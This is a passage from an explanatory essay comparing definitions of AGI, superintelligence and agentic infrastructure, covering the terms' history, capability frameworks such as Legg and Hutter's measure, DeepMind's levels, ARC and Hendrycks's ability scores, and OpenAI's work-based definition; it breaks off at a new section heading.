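# AGI, superintelligence and agentic infrastructure: what each definition requires and how the choice changes forecasts

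## What do AGI, superintelligence and agentic infrastructure mean?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with roughly human-level ability across a wide range of tasks. Superintelligence (ASI) is AI that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in nearly all domains. Agentic infrastructure is everything outside an AI model that lets it act: computing power, memory, software tools, permissions, sensors and machines, including fleets of robots.

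AGI and superintelligence are ranges on a scale of cognitive ability. Agentic infrastructure is not on that scale, but many AI forecasts implicitly depend on it. For example, two people who agree completely about the pace of AI research could still give dates for superintelligence that are thirty years apart. One might expect it by 2030, meaning a brilliant reasoner in a data centre, while the other expects it around 2060, meaning mines and factories that run without people.

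### Where the words came from

The idea of superintelligence is older than either modern term. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good wrote about an "ultraintelligent machine", one that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, traces a now famous argument to Good's article. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine in the twentieth century (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*).

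Good's argument leaves out the step of building a machine after designing it. The omission matters little for a better program, which can be copied at almost no cost, but a better chip still has to be manufactured.

The phrase "artificial general intelligence" came three decades later, in Mark Gubrud's paper *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997). Gubrud feared that automated weapons production would destabilise the balance between great powers. Gubrud's AGI rivals or surpasses the human brain in complexity and speed, can acquire and reason with general knowledge, and is "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" where people would otherwise have to do the thinking. The examples include running a mine or a factory, flying an aeroplane and planning a battle. Such a system need not be conscious. It replaces human brains in these operations, and Gubrud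 assumed there would be trucks, presses and aircraft for it to run.

The term spread by another route. Around 2002, the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad, human-level abilities, under the working title "Real AI". Goertzel asked friends for a less controversial title, and Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel's *Who coined the term “AGI”?* (2011) adds that Gubrud's earlier use came to light only some years later. The new name was meant to contrast with narrow AI, meaning systems that do one kind of thing, such as play chess. Goertzel conceded in a MIRI interview, *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), that narrow AI is real AI too, which was the problem with the working title. The published book, *Artificial general intelligence* (Goertzel and Pennachin, 2007), used the name for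 research that aimed directly at engineering general intelligence in the short term.

The "general" in AGI originally referred to breadth. Even then it was a matter of degree because, as Goertzel admits, no real system will ever be totally general.

The usual meaning of "superintelligence" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, defined it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Social skills and wisdom count as fields, as does creativity in science. A company or the scientific community does not qualify because, although each can do things that no individual can, each is worse than one person at many tasks. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* became a bestseller and helped to popularise the word, according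 to an archived Wikipedia article, *Nick Bostrom*. The definition quoted in that article is a little looser than the 1998 one because it requires the intellect to greatly exceed the performance of "humans" rather than that of the best human brains.

Meanwhile, the term AGI has come to mean something more demanding. OpenAI suggested in September 2026 that AGI had arrived or was imminent, and the journalist George Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, asked researchers what the term now means. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google replied that many people who say AGI today mean superintelligence, or something about consciousness or souls. Musser notes that AGI arrived several years ago by some of the older definitions.

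### Ability, level and means

Distinguishing between a system's ability, level and means clears up much of this confusion. Ability is what the system can work out or learn. Level is how well it does so compared with people, and describing it requires specifying which people and how far above or below them the system is. Means are what the system can access and act on.

How general a system is and how well it performs can vary independently. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, as Musser points out, while the first large language models were general but could barely write a paragraph. Level also varies by domain. In *Superintelligent*, Eliezer Yudkowsky grades performance within a single domain from subhuman through par-human and two degrees of superhuman to optimal, where no improvement is possible. An ordinary careful adult already plays tic-tac-toe optimally, so a superintelligence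 could only draw against them. Researchers call the profile of today's AI jagged because it is far above human level in some areas and below it in others, so a single number for its level leaves out most of what one would want to know.

Most of the standard schemes leave out the means by which an AI acts on the world. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) is typical in defining narrow AI, AGI and ASI as levels of capability. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a long Google DeepMind study of what might follow AGI, makes the omission explicit. It remarks in a footnote that the interfaces through which AI interacts with the world will "matter greatly", then puts them out of scope, along with any forecast about general robotics. That is a sensible way to limit a paper, but it means that a date for ASI in this sense is not a date for automated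 factories.

Building a bridge illustrates the distinction. Suppose an AI has the ability to turn a river survey, the expected traffic and a budget into drawings that a competent engineer would sign. A second AI has the same ability at a much higher level. It finishes its drawings in an afternoon, and they are better than those of any engineering firm in the world, because the bridge needs less steel and lasts longer. But it still produces only drawings. A third AI also has the means to build the bridge, because it orders the steel, holds the permits, and directs the cranes and pile drivers.

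A mediocre designer that controls the cranes will build a mediocre bridge, while even the best design stays a file until somebody acts on it. A superb designer may not need its own cranes if it has a bank account and can hire contractors. Bridge design is also only one task. To be an AGI, the competent designer would have to be as competent at nearly everything else that people do with their minds, and a superintelligence would have to be superb at all of it. Neither the added breadth nor the added skill would give the designer control of any cranes.

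### What counts as infrastructure

A model is a trained neural network that takes in text, images or other data and produces an output. A harness is the software around a model that gives it information, stores its notes and carries out its actions. An agent combines a model and a harness to plan and take steps towards a goal, such as buying a plane ticket, rather than only replying to a user.

"Agentic infrastructure" has no settled definition. The most careful account is of a related term, "agent infrastructure", which Chan, Wei and colleagues define in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) as technical systems and shared protocols, external to agents, that shape how agents interact with their surroundings. Examples are IDs that distinguish agents, channels through which agents communicate, and ways to undo an agent's mistakes. They compare agents to drivers, who improve with training,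 and agent infrastructure to traffic lights and roundabouts. They exclude systems an agent needs to operate at all, such as memory and cloud computing, and consider only agents in digital environments.

Other sources define agentic infrastructure differently. Metavert's *Agentic Infrastructure* covers the full technology stack, from silicon and energy to the models. Gayton's trade-press article *Nvidia and CoreWeave rethink agentic AI infrastructure* (2026) applies the term to processors and to sandboxes, which are sealed-off computing environments where agents can run code. *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (2026) uses it for the protocols, services and platforms between agents and the rest of the world. The shared standards that the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation (2025) oversees, such as the Model Context Protocol for connecting models to tools and data, also fit this definition.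 When a chip maker and a standards body both say that agentic infrastructure is growing fast, they may mean different things.

For comparing forecasts, it is useful to separate the model from everything it uses to think and act. From here on, agentic infrastructure means everything outside the model that lets it act. This definition is broader than Chan and colleagues', because it includes memory, computing power and physical machines, but narrower than Metavert's, because it excludes the model.

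Infrastructure and ability overlap somewhat. A harness counts as infrastructure, but a model that can keep notes will solve problems that the same model would fail without them, so better infrastructure can also raise measured ability. Benjamin Todd makes this point in *Do we already have AGI?* about benchmarks, the fixed sets of tasks researchers use to score and compare systems. Todd expects a newer model in a harness to beat an older model's score on a test of general intelligence, especially on memory. The overlap is much smaller for robots and factories, since access to them doesn't make a model better at algebra, for example.

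### Four questions for any definition

Forecasters usually report a median forecast, the date by which they give the event a 50% chance of having happened. They also argue about takeoff, the period in which AI goes from one stated milestone, often AGI, to a much higher one, often superintelligence. Bostrom was already asking in the 1990s how quickly superintelligence would follow human-level AI. Neither a median nor a takeoff speed means much unless the milestones are defined. Four questions cover most of what a definition requires: which tasks count, which humans are the comparison, what cost and speed the definition allows, and whether the ability must be in use or only has to exist.

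Definitions of AGI differ mainly in whether the tasks they require include physical work. METR's *AGI*, a 2025 overview from a group that tests AI systems, uses the term for AI that "automates the vast majority of non-physical work", does it as well as an expert would, and can complete complicated projects that take several months. It treats general-purpose robotics as a possible later development. Gubrud's definition, by contrast, requires AGI to be able to run a mine. Many definitions rely on the word "cognitive", but those that list only "cognitive tasks" often leave it unclear whether controlling a body counts as one, since flying an aeroplane or threading a cable through a wall takes both thought and physical skill.

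Definitions of AGI compare machines with different groups of people, so the same machine can get different labels. Genewein and colleagues define AGI as matching the median human on most cognitive tasks. They reserve ASI for systems that outperform large groups of experts, but say that a system at expert level across a broad set of tasks would arguably already be a form of superintelligence, between AGI and ASI. In the Keep the Future Human essay *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, "full" AGI means matching or beating top experts at essentially all human cognitive tasks. A machine that exactly matched top experts at everything would therefore be AGI by the essay's definition and arguably an early superintelligence by Genewein and colleagues'. The essay's explanation is that people differ so much at any given kind of work that there is no "human level".

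*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that human intelligence is itself a bundle of specialised skills, and that how fast a system learns important new tasks is a better measure than any comparison with people. Someone would still have to decide which tasks are important.

Comparing an AI with humans also depends on what tools and how much time the humans have. A reader commenting on Todd's essay points out that a mathematician is far more capable with pencil and paper than without, and more capable still with mathematical software. With no limit on tools or time, humans could match any superintelligence by first building one and then asking it for the answer. Genewein and colleagues rule this out by fixing the humans' resources. Their ASI must reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years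 with 2010 technology, and must do so in perhaps a tenth of the time.

Including a cost limit in the definition of AGI can move its forecast arrival by years. Some definitions count an AI only if it does the work for no more than a skilled person would charge, while others set no price limit. Genewein and colleagues estimate conservatively that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload will fall at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. An AI that could do everything a human expert does, but at a thousand times the expert's price, would need about five more years to become competitive. Two forecasters who expect the same machine on the same day could therefore give AGI dates five years apart if only one of them uses a definition with a price limit.

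Finally, definitions differ in whether an AI must be in use or only exist. Todd argues that there is no AGI until someone has built the software a model needs, which he considers a large part of the challenge. He is responding to the common claim that AGI is already here because the raw intelligence exists and lacks only the right software. He also doubts that software is all that's missing, since some of the gaps look like gaps in skill. Other definitions, listed by METR, require large economic effects, such as $100 billion in profits or 10% growth in world output. The most capable AI imaginable would fail both tests for as long as its owners kept it in the laboratory. METR's own definition is ambiguous, because an AI that "automates" most non-physical work could be one that is able to do the work or one that is already doing it. Years of hiring decisions, regulation and construction may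 lie between the two.

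## What does AGI require when it is defined by thinking abilities?

A system meets a definition based on thinking abilities as soon as it has those abilities. The definition must still specify which abilities count and how much of each is enough, and four well-known definitions do this in very different ways.

### A score across every possible environment

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, wanted a definition that would work for any system at all, from flies and dogs to machines unlike anything alive. They condensed many informal definitions into "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and turned that phrase into a formula:

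$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

- $\pi$ is the agent, which can be anything that takes in observations and rewards and chooses actions, such as a program or a person pressing buttons.
- $\mu$ is an environment, such as a game of chess, which sends the agent observations and rewards.
- $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
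- $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- $K(\mu)$ is the environment's complexity: the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- $\Upsilon(\pi)$, the sum over all environments, is the agent's universal intelligence.

In this framework, rewards stand in for goals. An agent learns what to do from rewards, just as a dog learns a trick from treats without any explanation, so it doesn't need language.

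The factor $2^{-K(\mu)}$ makes simple environments count for more. Each extra bit of complexity halves the weight, so a 10-bit environment has a weight of 1/1,024 and a 20-bit one about a millionth. Legg and Hutter justify this with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. After 2, 4, 6, 8 most people expect 10, although a polynomial that continues with 58 also fits those four numbers. The weights are meant to reward agents that also prefer the simpler guess.

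A toy example shows how this favours breadth. Suppose there were only three environments, with complexities of 3, 5 and 10 bits, and the 10-bit one was chess. A generalist that gets 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1 of the available reward scores 0.8/8 + 0.6/32 + 0.1/1,024, or about 0.119. A chess computer that gets all the reward at chess and none elsewhere scores 1/1,024, or about 0.001. Legg and Hutter likewise say that Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion in 1997, would have a very low universal intelligence.

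Nobody can calculate the score exactly. To be sure of $K(\mu)$, one would have to rule out every shorter program, but some of those programs run forever and no general method can tell which. The score also sums over infinitely many environments. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) describes it as "only asymptotically computable", which means estimates can get closer without anyone knowing how close they are. In practice, a tester could generate environments at random, run the agent in each, and weight the results.

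The score also depends on the choice of programming language. If the language has a built-in command for chess, the program for chess is very short, so chess counts for a lot. Legg and Hutter expected this to matter little for highly intelligent machines, but they concede that it can change which of two agents scores higher. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to link intelligence to good decisions in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a justification for the formula.

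The main problem with using this measure to forecast when AGI will arrive is that it has no score marked as human level. Legg and Hutter did not know what a person would score. They wondered whether some learning algorithms might do about as well as a person, since much of the brain specialises in handling input from human senses. Genewein and colleagues still use the measure in 2026, but they have to place AGI on it by other means, near the performance of today's median person.

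### Percentiles of skilled adults

DeepMind's best-known framework starts from the comparison with people instead. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2024), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, first published in 2023, sort AI systems into a grid. One side of the grid is performance, in six levels:

| Level | Performance |
| --- | --- |
| 0: No AI | Not applicable |
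| 1: Emerging | Comparable to an unskilled human |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| 4: Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than all humans |

The other dimension is generality. A narrow system does a clearly limited task, while a general one handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, is Virtuoso Narrow AI. According to *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025), the chatbots of around 2024 were only Emerging AGI, and no system had yet reached the higher levels of AGI.

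The names themselves cause confusion. Because "Emerging AGI" contains the word AGI, two people can cite the same grid and disagree about whether AGI arrived with the first good chatbots or, if they mean Competent AGI, was still years away.

Competent AGI is also more demanding than "50th percentile" suggests. The comparison is with adults who have the relevant skill, so the system is compared with translators at translation and with tax advisers at tax advice. Nobody is as good as the median professional at most kinds of mental work, so a Competent AGI would have a broader range of skills than any human, even if it were only average by professional standards at each task.

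The grid has no list of tasks, only a principle that they should have real-world social, economic or artistic value, so "most tasks" is hard to check. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also object to having just two columns, since a system that can do half of all office work fits neither well. They propose five levels of generality. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) adds a single middle column, "Broad", to the same grid.

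### Learning a lot from a little

Morris and colleagues judge a system by what it can do, regardless of how. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) calls this a mistake because he thinks skill is poor evidence of intelligence in a machine. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have a general ability to learn, and could have used it to learn something else. A chess program may have no such ability, because its developers can write the skill in by hand or produce it through enormous amounts of practice.

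Chollet's example is OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2. It practised for the equivalent of 45,000 years and beat top human players. Within days of its opening to the public, non-champions found reliable ways to beat it. It could also handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, while a strong human can play well with an unfamiliar character on the first try.

Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In the version of the formula that asks only for a sufficient level of skill, this is

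$$I = \underset{T \in scope}{\mathrm{Avg}} \left[ \omega_T \, \theta_T \sum_{C} P_C \cdot \frac{GD}{P + E} \right]$$

$T$ is a task within some chosen scope, such as everything people can learn to do. $\theta_T$ is the level of skill that counts as solving the task, and $\omega_T$ is how much one values solving it. $C$ is a possible course of training that gets the system to that level, and $P_C$ is its probability. In the fraction, which contains the main idea, $GD$ is the generalisation difficulty, or how far the final test goes beyond what the system's starting state and training would already let it solve. $P$ stands for priors, the relevant knowledge a system starts with, and $E$ for experience, the relevant new information it receives during training.

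Suppose two systems reach the same skill on a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.4. The first had priors of 0.2 and experience of 0.2, so its fraction is 0.4/0.4, or 1. The second had priors of 0.5 and experience of 0.7, so its fraction is 0.4/1.2, or a third. The first is therefore three times as intelligent on this task.

Legg and Hutter's score also rewards fast learning, but it puts no limit on computing power. They point out that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, nobody would call the rat more intelligent just because its brain was smaller. Chollet disagrees with them more sharply about scope. He considers a universal scale unsound and would measure general AI against people, on tasks people can learn.

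Chollet's formula has the same practical problem as Legg and Hutter's, because it relies on the lengths of shortest programs. His substitute is a set of puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids, and the test-taker has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. A rule might be to complete a symmetrical pattern or to extend a line until it bounces off an obstacle. The puzzles require no language or school knowledge, only concepts that infants seem to grasp, such as objects, small numbers, simple geometry and the idea that agents have goals. Developers never see the 200 puzzles in the private test set, so they can't prepare for them individually.

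Later versions came closer to measuring efficiency directly. ARC-AGI-2 was a response to systems that had beaten the original with sheer computing power, and the best entry in its 2025 competition solved 24% of the private set, according to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026). *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) puts the AI in unfamiliar interactive environments and compares the number of moves it needs to solve them with the number people need. Counting moves captures the system's experience in the new environment but not what it learned beforehand, so it measures only part of the denominator in Chollet's fraction.

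*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of results, found that systems with similar accuracy on the puzzles differed more than a thousandfold in efficiency, which is some evidence that performance and efficiency are distinct. It is less certain that the puzzles measure general intelligence. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* raises the possibility that they measure only a talent for that class of puzzle. Chollet acknowledged in 2019 that nobody had shown that ARC scores predict anything else, and that the test might turn out to have unintelligent shortcuts, as chess did. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts efficient learning as one sign of intelligence but questions whether intelligence consists only of that.

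### Ten abilities at 10% each

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that at least equals a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency". To make this testable, the paper uses the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists developed over a century by studying which test results tend to rise and fall together. The theory divides general intelligence into broad abilities and many narrower ones. The paper scores an AI on ten broad abilities, each worth up to 10 points, and counts a total of 100% as AGI.

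| Ability | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Spelling to long documents | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | New problems, planning, other people's beliefs | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Keeping information in mind and changing it | 2 | 4 |
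| Long-term memory storage | Retaining new information from experience | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge quickly without inventing it | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and making images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5's total is 9 + 10 + 10 + 7 + 4 + 0 + 4 + 4 + 6 + 3 = 57, and GPT-4's is 8 + 6 + 4 + 0 + 2 + 0 + 4 + 0 + 0 + 3 = 27. These scores are from October 2025, and OpenAI has since replaced both models. The definition's website, also by Hendrycks and colleagues, lists scores for only these two.

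A system's score depends partly on the grader's judgement. Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks, with examples, and let anyone grade a system on them using the best tests available. For instance, a grader might test memory storage by asking the AI what it and the user discussed yesterday. This flexibility makes the definition harder to cheat than a fixed set of questions, but two graders could give the same model different totals.

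### What an average hides

The total score is an ordinary average, so strength in one ability makes up for weakness in another. Low scores reduce a geometric mean much more, because it multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, and a single zero makes the result zero. GPT-5 scores zero on memory storage and GPT-4 scores zero on four abilities, so both have a geometric mean of 0%.

The better average depends on whether strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. Extra skill at calculus doesn't help an assistant remember past conversations, and many jobs depend on remembering what happened last week. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge this, warning that a system could score 90% overall while scoring zero on memory storage, and that this kind of amnesia would severely limit what it could do. They compare such a system to an engine, whose power depends on its weakest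 parts.

But the geometric mean is too sensitive to scores near zero. If GPT-5 had scored 1 point for memory storage instead of 0, its total would have risen from 57% to 58%, while its geometric mean would have risen from 0% to about 49%. Even a tenth of a point, which would round to zero, would have raised the geometric mean to about 39%. The geometric mean also gives GPT-4 and GPT-5 the same score, although GPT-5 was clearly much better. A zero in this table is a good reason to look at memory, but it shouldn't decide how models are ranked.

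*The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) proposes replacing averages with a threshold for each family of abilities. A system reaches a level only if its worst result in every family passes the threshold. GPT-5 would fail at any threshold above zero, and it would be obvious why. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend reporting the full profile alongside the total.

The choice of average does not change what counts as AGI under this definition, because both averages reach 100% only when all ten scores are perfect. It does change how far away AGI looks. The total rose by 30 points between a 2023 model and a 2025 one, and at 15 points a year the remaining 43 would take until about 2028. The memory storage score did not improve over the same period, so extrapolating from it gives no date.

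The zero for memory also depends on what counts as part of the model and what counts as infrastructure. Developers work around weak storage by giving a model very long documents and transcripts, and around unreliable recall by letting it search. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions", and think long inputs are expensive and fail on work that takes days or weeks of accumulated context. On this view, the notes a harness keeps do not count as memory, although a user who asks what happened yesterday and gets the right answer may not care about the difference.

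### DeepMind's ten faculties

Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose a framework in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper. They prefer to test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because outsiders often can't separate the model from the rest. They admit that a system with a better harness then counts as more intelligent, and that some tools would spoil particular tests. For example, if a system can search the internet for historical events, answering questions about them no longer shows that it remembers them.

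Burnell and colleagues also count ten abilities, but not the same ten: perception, generation (producing outputs such as speech, text and movements), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing what one knows), executive functions such as planning, problem solving, and social cognition. They don't give mathematics its own category. They also leave out speed, which they would measure separately because it depends partly on hardware and networks. Dropping speed from Hendrycks and colleagues' table would have raised GPT-5's score from 57% to 60%.

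In this procedure, evaluators give the AI a wide range of unpublished tasks for each faculty, and give the same tasks to a large sample of people under the same conditions. They then plot the percentage of people the AI beats on each faculty, without combining the results into a total score. If the AI falls below the human median on one faculty, it probably can't do some things that most people can.

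The paper plots only hypothetical systems, so it provides no update to GPT-5's score of 57%. Many of the necessary tests, especially those for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, did not exist when the paper came out in March 2026. Google opened a public competition to create these tests, which *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced along with the framework.

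### Why movement doesn't count

Hendrycks and colleagues leave out motor skills and the sense of touch because they want to measure the mind, not the quality of its sensors or actuators (devices, such as motors or grippers, that turn signals into movement).

A person with a broken arm is no less intelligent, so a definition of AGI based on thinking abilities can reasonably ignore a robot's hardware. It has less reason to ignore motor skill, because two pianists with equally good hands can play very differently, and most of the difference is in their brains. Some of Hendrycks and colleagues' tests come close to testing movement. In one, the AI must say which path a zip should follow to close a suitcase, and in another it must draw circles with a mouse as fast as it can. An AI could pass both tests without being able to close a real suitcase.

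The other definitions treat movement differently:

- **Legg and Hutter** draw no line between mental and physical tasks. An action is a signal, whether it moves a chess piece or a robot arm, so controlling a simulated arm is one environment among infinitely many. Owning an arm adds nothing to the score.
- **Morris and colleagues** require only non-physical tasks for AGI. Physical ability makes a system more general in their view, but is not a prerequisite, as *Defining AI Agents* (2026) notes.
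- **Chollet** sets aside inborn reflexes and body control as too specific to matter, unless someone wants to build an artificial human body.
- **Burnell and colleagues** do list motor control, including control of robotic actuators, under generation. But they leave open how to combine the scores within a faculty, so excellent writing and speech could hide clumsy movement.

None of the four definitions gives much reason to expect that the first AGI will be able to do physical tasks such as making a bed. Hendrycks and colleagues use a separate term, "Replacement AI", for a system that does almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people.

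### Do human tests suit machines?

Psychologists designed intelligence tests for people, and the tests rely on assumptions about them, such as that nobody has practised the questions. Chollet points out that developers can study the questions, solve them and put the answers into a program, as one researcher did in the 1960s for geometric analogies. The program's score then reflects the developer's intelligence. Chollet also would not use a list of human abilities as a template for testing machines, because psychologists still disagree about the list and it may be too human-centred.

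Hendrycks and colleagues partly address this by suggesting that testers reword questions and add new, similar ones, which should catch simple memorisation. Burnell and colleagues go further by keeping all the questions secret and having a third party check the results. Neither measure addresses the deeper worry that a test score may not mean the same thing for a machine as for a person. People who do well on one kind of test tend to do well on others, so a few tests reveal a lot about them. GPT-5 scored 10 for mathematics and 0 for memory storage, which suggests that we shouldn't assume the same of AI.

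The objection is much stronger against high scores than low ones. A machine can pass a reasoning test using methods that don't carry over to other problems. But if it fails a memory test because it can't recall what it discussed with someone yesterday, it lacks a useful ability, whatever psychologists designed the test to measure.

### Does it matter that the weights are arbitrary?

Hendrycks and colleagues weighted the ten abilities equally to favour breadth, and they say that other weights would be reasonable. If each ability could be worth anywhere from 5% to 15%, GPT-5's score could be as low as 43.5% or as high as 70.5%. No set of weights can put GPT-4 ahead, because GPT-5 did at least as well on all ten abilities. A perfect score also stays perfect under any weights. So "57% of the way to AGI" means little, but the conclusion that GPT-5 is better than GPT-4 and not AGI doesn't depend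 on the weights.

The mathematical definitions have the same problem, though it is less visible. Legg and Hutter's weights depend on the choice of programming language, and Chollet's formula includes an explicitly subjective value for each task.

### Which adults?

Hendrycks and colleagues use "well-educated adult" to mean more than someone with a degree. A score of 100% represents a highly proficient person who has mastered everything the tests cover, from calculus to musical rhythm, and many graduates would fall short of it. The paper's examples are also in English and include questions on US history, so a well-educated adult from Jakarta might lose points for reasons unrelated to intelligence.

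Burnell and colleagues compare AI with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. They don't call any particular profile AGI, but a natural threshold would be scoring above the median on all ten faculties. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would meet it. People who are good at one tend to be good at others, so the actual share is larger, but it is still well under half.

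Genewein and colleagues note that the comparison group also changes as education and technology improve. An AI that beats the median adult of 2026 might therefore not beat the median adult of 2050.

Even if a system had a perfect profile, an employer would not know from it whether to use the system. Hendrycks and colleagues say their score does not directly predict automation, because it leaves out the specialised know-how that most jobs need. Burnell and colleagues likewise want anyone who deploys an AI to test it on the actual work.

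## What does AGI require when it is defined by work?

Under definitions based on work, an AI counts as AGI if it can do people's jobs, whatever abilities it uses.

The best-known definition of this kind is in OpenAI's charter, published in April 2018, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The charter also makes a promise that depends on knowing what would count as AGI. If another project that shares OpenAI's values and cares about safety comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project succeeds within two years.

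### The charter, phrase by phrase

"Highly autonomous" excludes tools that need a person to direct them. An AI would not count if it drafted better contracts than a lawyer but needed a lawyer to supply the right facts and check every clause. The charter doesn't say how much autonomy is enough. It is unclear, for example, whether an AI that worked alone for a week before asking its manager a question would count, though it would be more independent than many employees.

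The plural "systems" doesn't rule out a collection of a few hundred narrow AI products, each better than people at one kind of work, such as billing, driving or translation, that together cover most work. Few people would call that collection AGI.

"Outperform humans" requires more than matching them, but it doesn't specify which humans. Most adults can't do most jobs, so the sensible comparison is with people who do the job for a living. Even then, beating the average radiologist is much easier than beating the best one. The phrase also leaves out cost, so an AI too expensive for anyone to use might still qualify.

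"Most" presumably means more than half, but the share could be measured in jobs, tasks, hours or pay. "Economically valuable" is also unclear in some cases, such as cooking for one's family, which is valuable but unpaid.

People who restate the charter's definition often change it. Fortune (2025) described it as covering most economically valuable "cognitive tasks", a restriction the charter lacks, and required AI only to match humans at them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, also accepts performance "at or above human level" and drops the word "autonomous". OpenAI's own *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses a looser definition that doesn't mention work: AI systems that are "generally smarter than humans". An AI could meet some of these definitions years before the others.

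The vagueness has already caused arguments. Around the start of 2026, the policy writer Dean Ball claimed that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 met OpenAI's definition. Ajeya Cotra, who edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, disagreed because the model still could not do some useful things that people can, such as run a vending machine at a profit. Examples like this are strong evidence against the claim that an AI can do virtually all cognitive work, but weaker evidence against the claim that it can do "most" work, which allows for many failures. Testing the "most" claim would require counting how much of the work the AI can do.

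### Does "work" include physical jobs?

OpenAI's charter doesn't settle this question, which matters more than any of the other ambiguities. The jobs that people can do from home give a rough idea of how much it matters, since they need little more than a computer and a phone.

In *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?*, Dingel and Neiman (2020) used government surveys of what each job involves to classify every US occupation by whether it could be done from home. They ruled out jobs that required daily outdoor work, for example. They found that people could do 37% of US jobs entirely from home, and that these jobs paid 46% of all wages.

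Suppose an AI outperforms people at every remote job and at nothing else. If physical jobs count as work, the AI falls short of "most" work, clearly by number of jobs and narrowly by pay. If they don't count, it has mastered all the work that does, though it would need only half of the remote jobs to qualify, or about 18.5% of all jobs. Whether physical jobs count is left unstated, yet including them nearly triples the share of all jobs that an AI must master, from 18.5% to 50%.

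In *Ability to work from home*, US Bureau of Labor Statistics economists Dey, Frazis and Loewenstein (2020) applied the same classification to a survey of about 10,000 employees. They found a somewhat higher share, with 44% in occupations where remote work was feasible. The share was 87% in management, business and finance, and almost zero in construction, production and transport.

But jobs aren't all or nothing. Nurses write notes and builders prepare quotes, and an AI could take over those tasks without touching a patient or a brick. If it did all the remote jobs plus 21% of the work in the other jobs, it would reach half of all work:

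$$0.37 + 0.21 \times 0.63 \approx 0.50$$

By pay, it would need only about 7% of the work in the other jobs, assuming that each job's pay is spread evenly over its tasks:

$$0.46 + 0.07 \times 0.54 \approx 0.50$$

A forecaster who includes physical work in the definition of AGI could still expect an AI without a robot to meet it if the definition counts tasks, but not if it counts whole jobs.

These figures are only a proxy, because they describe where a person can do a job, not whether an AI can do it. A therapist can work by video, but some patients will insist on a human. The figures also come from 2020 and from a rich country. Hicks (2020) reports in *The number of people who can telework is higher than was estimated* that Dingel and Neiman put the share of jobs that can be done remotely above 40% in Sweden and the United Kingdom but below 25% in Mexico and Turkey. Since this share is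 generally smaller in poorer countries, an AI confined to computers would be further from doing most of the world's work than from doing most of America's.

### Any remote job

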